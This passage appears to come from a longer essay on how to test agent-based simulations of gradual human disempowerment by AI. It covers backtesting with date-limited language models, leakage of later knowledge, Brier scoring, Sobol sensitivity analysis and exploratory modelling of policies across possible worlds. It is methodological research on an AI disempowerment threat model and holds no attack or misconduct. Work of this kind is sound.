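Removing a chatbot for a few weeks can test a simulation's short-run behaviour. But gradual disempowerment would take decades, so modellers have no real final outcome to compare with the simulated one. The AI systems of 2050 will also differ from any that modellers can simulate today, so a result that depends on how current language models bargain or vote may not apply to them.

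Even after the outcome is known, there will be only one history to check a model against. If the model gives a 30 per cent chance that people lose most of their influence by 2060, either result is compatible with that forecast. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, describes how the Forecasting Research Institute avoids this problem when it tests AI forecasters. It uses Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilisations, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play on as often as they like, which they cannot do with a real society. They can then see the spread of outcomes and measure the effect of the change.

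People may also change course after hearing a forecast. Suppose a model correctly gives a 60 per cent chance of a severe loss of influence without a new policy and a 20 per cent chance with it. If publishing these figures makes governments 75 per cent likely to adopt the policy, the actual chance becomes 0.75 × 20 + 0.25 × 60, or 30 per cent. Anyone who compared this with only the 60 per cent figure would wrongly conclude that the model had greatly overestimated the risk.

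Modellers should therefore publish a separate forecast for each policy. Wossnig similarly argues that these models are good at comparing taxes under stated assumptions but bad at predicting who will own the capital in a given year. However, forecasts that depend on a policy are also hard to score because, as Alexander points out, the policy and the outcome may share a cause. If countries that restrict AI in hospitals later have more doctors, the restrictions may have worked, or strong medical unions may have secured both.

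### Rerunning past transitions

Modellers can test a simulation by starting it before a past economic change, giving it only the information available then, and comparing its results with what happened. American farming is a good test case. About a fifth of American workers farmed in 1930 and about 4 per cent did in 1970, yet the federal farm subsidies that began in 1933 outlasted the decline. A model that tied political influence to a group's share of the workforce would wrongly predict that the subsidies would disappear.

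The language models that play farmers and politicians in such a test have already learned the outcome from their training data. Nie (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, tested language models on 2,226 dated American facts, including stock prices and interest-rate decisions. GPT-5 answered 76 per cent of them correctly, against about 27 per cent by chance, but claimed to know only 38 per cent. Instructing models to answer as of a past date removed most of their claims to know the facts but left their accuracy unchanged. A simulated banker who is told that it is 1929 may therefore sell his shares in September because the model has learned about the October crash, yet give intuition as the reason.

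*Lookahead Bias in Large Language Models* (Wu, 2026) surveys two remedies: removing identifying details from the text, or training a model only on text from before the period. Removing details may work for a news story about one company, but a country that mechanises its farms between a stock market crash and a world war is easy to recognise even if it is renamed.

Testing models on years in their training data can also make the wrong one look best. Vatsal (2026), in *NoLBERT Calls It*, tried to predict which words executives would say on earnings calls. The model, NoLBERT, was trained on text published between 1976 and 1995, then adapted to call transcripts up to 2023. On events in 2025 and 2026, it did as well as models trained on modern text. But tests on years in the models' training data inflated one modern model's results 5.5 times as much as NoLBERT's, so anyone choosing between the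 two on past data would have favoured the modern model for the wrong reason.

### What a model from 1930 can and cannot repair

In the interview with Wiblin, Duvenaud proposed testing forecasts with language models whose training text stops at a date such as 1950. He has since helped build one, trained on English text published before 1931, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) present in *Introducing talkie*. They tested it on descriptions of historical events and found that it assigned lower probabilities to descriptions of events after the cut-off, especially those from the 1950s and 1960s.

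Such a model could simulate farmers in 1930 without information about most of what came next, but keeping later text out of its training data is difficult. When asked about the president in 1936, an early version of talkie named Franklin Roosevelt and listed the Agricultural Adjustment Act, which started the farm subsidies, among his laws. If a simulated Congress built on that version voted to support farmers, the vote might only reflect text about the real Congress doing so. Some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany still leaked into the later, larger version.

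*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) traces one cause of such leaks to library records, which sometimes date a journal by its first issue. Volumes printed decades later can then pass a filter meant to exclude them. The paper's own model, TypewriterLM, learned about the American Civil Rights Act of 1964 this way.

Leaks seem rare in tests, partly because these models retain so little of their training data. One version of TypewriterLM gave correct details about 20.3 per cent of events before its cut-off and 0.6 per cent of events after it. If it retains leaked events at the same rate as events before the cut-off, and none of its correct answers were guesses, about 3 per cent of the later events (0.6/20.3) had leaked into its training data. The true figure could be higher, because a leaked event probably appears in fewer documents and is less likely to be retained.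 Luo and colleagues add that later social values may have leaked too, which would be harder to detect than leaked dates or names.

Limiting the training text also makes the agents less capable. Talkie does worse on average than a model of the same design trained on the modern web with the same amount of computing, even after Levine and colleagues remove questions that would make no sense in 1930. In *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) therefore treat the accuracy of their date-limited models as a conservative lower bound. If a test fails, either the theory of society or the language model could be at fault.

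Old text does not represent everyone. Nearly 98 per cent of TypewriterLM's training text comes from books in Harvard's library, which contain little writing by farm labourers. Developers also have to teach a model to hold a conversation, and Levine and colleagues used a modern Claude model to judge talkie's answers during this stage. After this training, an early version of talkie spoke in bulleted lists. Using a modern judge might also make simulated citizens more agreeable than people were in 1930, which would weaken their protests.

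For recent changes, *DatedGPT* (2026) offers a series of models with a training data cut-off for each year from 2013 to 2024. The training data for a model with a cut-off before 2023 would not include Italy's ban on ChatGPT, which removes one obstacle to using the ban as a test. But the models have 1.3 billion parameters, which is probably too small to simulate an accountant convincingly.

A cut-off date does not remove the modeller's own hindsight. Someone building the farm simulation today knows that tractors mattered and that a war would draw workers to the cities, and may choose the rules accordingly. Wu and colleagues warn that supposed predictions often only restate known patterns. There are also few past transitions to test a model on. With five cases, a model that guessed at random whether a group gained or lost influence would have a 19 per cent chance of getting at least four right.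 The hypothesis is also about machines that could replace workers, soldiers and officials at once, and no past transition involved such machines.

### Predicting the next few years

Modellers can avoid hindsight altogether by publishing predictions about the near future and waiting. The predictions should cover parts of the process, such as the labour share, delegation and how often people successfully contest AI decisions. Each needs a date, a probability and a named data source that will settle it. The Brier score measures the error as (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the predicted probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The following invented example compares two models.

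| Prediction for the end of 2028 | Model A | Model B | Happened? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour share falls by over one point | 30% | 70% | Yes |
| Accountants delegate half their hours | 80% | 60% | Yes |
| Appeals overturn a tenth of AI benefit decisions | 40% | 20% | No |
| Average Brier score | 0.23 | 0.10 | |

Lower scores are better, and answering 50 per cent to everything, which requires no knowledge, scores 0.25. Model A did hardly better than that. Three predictions are far too few to prefer Model B with confidence, especially since one surprise, such as a recession, could affect all three.

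One forecast of this kind can already be checked against the outcome. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that most forecasters on a panel expected people to use AI for 4 per cent of work tasks by the end of 2025, and that the actual figure was 5.7 per cent. Forecasting AI use is close to forecasting delegation, although a worker who uses AI for a task may still make all the decisions in it.

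Success over a few years may be weak evidence about the following decades. The Pokhara town economy illustrated this on a small scale, as wealth ranks that looked fixed after two weeks had shifted considerably after 26 weeks. In the example of the invented state that lives on AI income, countries with very different futures also looked similar at first. Here *v* is again the responsiveness that institutions would preserve if no revenue came from people.

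| | *v* = 0 | *v* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of the economy after 5 years | 31.7% | 30.9% |
| State's responsiveness after 5 years | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| AI's share in the long run | 100% | 46% |

No real statistics could reliably detect a gap of 0.8 points in AI's share. The gap in responsiveness is about seven times as large on its own scale, so predictions about whether officials still act on complaints could distinguish the two futures earlier than predictions about the economy. Responsiveness is harder to measure, but this is a good reason to start measuring it now. Even then, different parameter values may predict the same next few years, just as the two rates of skill loss fitted the same study.

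### Comparing models with different mechanisms

If two models built on different mechanisms produce the same result, that result is less likely to be a quirk of one model. The comparison is informative only if both use the same starting population, the same path of AI capability and the same measure of influence. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether a difference in results comes from how the models represent society or from their inputs.

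Disagreement between models can be more useful than agreement when it comes from an assumption that can be tested. Korinek and Suh's model, for example, leaves workers a much larger share of income than Wossnig's simplest formula does, because in it people can compete with machines for automated tasks at lower pay. Economists could check fairly soon whether displaced workers do this by following the jobs and wages of people whose tasks AI has taken over. The result would be evidence about long-run forecasts that nobody can test directly.

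Agreement between models is weaker evidence when they share an assumption. Two models in which automation follows a fixed schedule will agree that high wages do not speed it up, because neither lets wages affect the schedule. A good record of prediction also does not settle which mechanism is right, since something can help predict an outcome without causing it, as a barometer does with the weather in an example from Zhao and colleagues.

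### Which assumptions drive the result

Global sensitivity analysis measures how much each uncertain parameter contributes to the spread of a model's results when all of them vary together. The first-order Sobol index of a parameter *X*ᵢ is

*S*ᵢ = Var(E[*Y* | *X*ᵢ]) / Var(*Y*)

where *Y* is the model's output. E[*Y* | *X*ᵢ] is the average output when *X*ᵢ stays at one value and everything else varies. The index is the fraction of the output's variance that would disappear, on average, if researchers learned the true value of *X*ᵢ.

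Suppose a model's output is how much influence people keep after 50 years, scored from 0 to 100, and the four combinations of two assumptions are equally likely.

| | Strong checks on government | Weak checks |
|---|---|---|
| Slow skill loss | 80 | 60 |
| Fast skill loss | 80 | 20 |

The four results have an average of 60 and a variance of 600. The averages for strong and weak checks are 80 and 40, which have a variance of 400, so the first-order index for checks is 400/600, or 0.67. For skill loss, the averages are 70 and 50, the variance is 100 and the first-order index is 0.17. The remaining 0.17 comes from the interaction, since the speed of skill loss matters only when checks are weak. Adding the interaction to each first-order index gives the total index, which is 0.83 for checks and 0.33 for skill loss. A modeller who started with strong checks and changed only the speed of skill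 loss would have seen no effect.

Wossnig varied eight parameters of the post-automation economy under a wealth tax, using about 1,150 runs. Wealth inequality depended most on the spread of investment returns between households, which had a total sensitivity index of about 0.61, followed by how long lucky households stay lucky, at 0.24. Tax avoidance and moving wealth abroad each had an index of about 0.05 or 0.06. The government's net worth depended almost entirely on how easily firms can replace labour with capital, which had an index of about 1.0.

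Wossnig warns that the small indices are imprecise. Some first-order estimates came out slightly negative, which is impossible for a true share of variance, and a second analysis of the same size put the indices for the two tax responses nearer 0.13. Wossnig still calls these responses an order of magnitude less important than the spread of returns, which fits the first analysis, but in the second they are about a fifth as important. More runs would settle this, which matters for judging whether rich people's reactions could undermine the tax.

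In a separate test, Wossnig changed one parameter at a time. Unemployment moved by more than 20 percentage points depending on how much of the fall in workers' income came from lost jobs instead of lower pay. Wossnig describes this parameter as the one with the weakest support in data, and running the simulation more times can't provide that support.

The indices also depend on the ranges the modeller chooses. In a model where each parameter simply adds to the result, doubling the width of one parameter's range quadruples its contribution to the variance. A parameter can therefore look unimportant because the modeller was too confident about its value and gave it too narrow a range.

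### Mechanisms outside the analysis

A sensitivity analysis divides up only the variation that the model can produce. Suppose the four-case model above left out people's ability to relearn lost skills, and that relearning would keep influence at 80 in every case. If relearning has a 50% chance of happening, adding it gives eight cases. The first-order index for checks on government falls from 0.67 to 0.25, and relearning has a total index of 0.63, the same as the total index for checks. Nothing in the original analysis could have shown that a factor was missing, because its indices already accounted for all of the variance. In Sahoo's model, where capacity can only decline, the long-run endpoint has no variance to divide up.

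Wossnig's main model assumes that the foreign company that owns the AI does nothing to avoid taxes on its income. In later experiments, Wossnig let the company book some of that income in other countries. With the full set of taxes, making the company more willing and able to do this cut the government's revenue from about 7.6 to 5.3 per cent of output and raised foreign ownership of the country's capital from about 34 to 48 per cent. Varying the original parameters could not have revealed this, because none of them described how the company would respond to taxes.

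The model still omits other responses. Wossnig notes that its agents follow fixed rules and form no expectations, so none of them prepares for a tax announced in advance. The company does not lobby, and its home government does not retaliate. These omissions are especially serious for claims about human influence, because that influence depends on how powerful organisations react when people try to restrain them.

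### Searching many possible worlds

Exploratory modelling, which Steven Bankes of the RAND Corporation named in 1993, uses many plausible models instead of trying to find the one correct model. The modeller lists plausible parameter values, mechanisms and paths of AI capability, combines them into thousands of possible worlds, and simulates each policy in each world. The modeller then looks for features shared by the worlds in which people lose influence, and for policies that prevent the loss in most of them.

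The invented state is simple enough to explore by hand. A world succeeds if the state stays at least half responsive to its citizens in the long run. Without protest or new policies, this happens if *v* is at least 0.23. One policy strengthens the courts and raises *v* by 0.1. Another protects protest. As before, protest has a strength, *m*, of 0.3 and may either keep its force or lose it as AI's share grows. The table shows the percentage of worlds that succeed when every value of *v* in the range is equally likely.

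| | *v* from 0 to 0.5 | *v* from 0 to 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| No new policy | 54% | 8% |
| Stronger courts | 74% | 48% |
| Protected protest that keeps its force | 86% | 72% |
| Protected protest that loses force | 65% | 30% |

The strongest argument for this approach is that people can make good decisions without knowing which world they live in. Nobody can reliably estimate the probability of any value of *v* decades from now, but both policies improve the odds in both columns, and their ranking does not depend on the range. The search also shows that evidence about how governments respond to strikes as they automate would be especially valuable, because protecting protest is better than strengthening the courts only if protest keeps its force. If the search finds plausible worlds where a policy fails, its designers can try to fix that weakness.

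Critics can reply that the result depends on which worlds the modeller chooses. Without any new policy, the success rate falls from 54 to 8 per cent when the modeller halves the range of *v*. A headline such as "people keep their influence in most scenarios" would therefore reflect the modeller's choices more than the future. Reporting the boundary, *v* = 0.23, avoids this problem because it is the same in both columns. But the boundary depends on the equations. It drops to 0.17 if they include protest that loses force, and to 0.07 if the protest keeps its force.

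The objection is right about percentages, and it weakens any ranking of policies that modellers have tested with only one mechanism. It does much less damage if they report results for each mechanism separately and invite critics to add simulated worlds in which the favoured policy fails. Even then, thousands of simulated worlds can all leave out the same thing.

### How quickly a capability path goes out of date

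The speed of AI progress is one of the easiest things to get wrong when choosing which worlds to simulate. Todd scored 18 months of forecasts and found that the general public and superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI researchers underestimated it by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

Todd's own forecasts show how large the errors could be. In August 2025, he predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 and 97 per cent in 2030. AI scored 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to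 a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, an outcome that a modeller would have left out by including only scenarios close to that median.

Some forecasts were closer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath in 2025 was 40 per cent, which was almost exactly right, although the median for a test of hacking skills was 20 points too low. Forecasters can therefore do quite well over a year, but a simulation of gradual disempowerment needs forecasts that cover decades.

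An error of a few years in the timing of AI progress can reverse a conclusion about policy. Suppose a simulation has AI reach some critical level in 2030, and a law to protect human oversight takes effect in 2029. If AI reaches that level in 2026 instead, the law takes effect three years too late, although nothing else in the model has changed. Wossnig calls the imposed path of automation the largest real-world uncertainty and describes it as "an input, not a result". Modellers should make that input easy to replace, and rerun their published studies when actual progress departs from it.

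However, faster progress on tests does not mean that everything else happens sooner by the same amount. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. A simulation that perfectly forecast FrontierMath scores would still have been wrong about 2026 if its firms had replaced their staff as soon as AI passed the tests.
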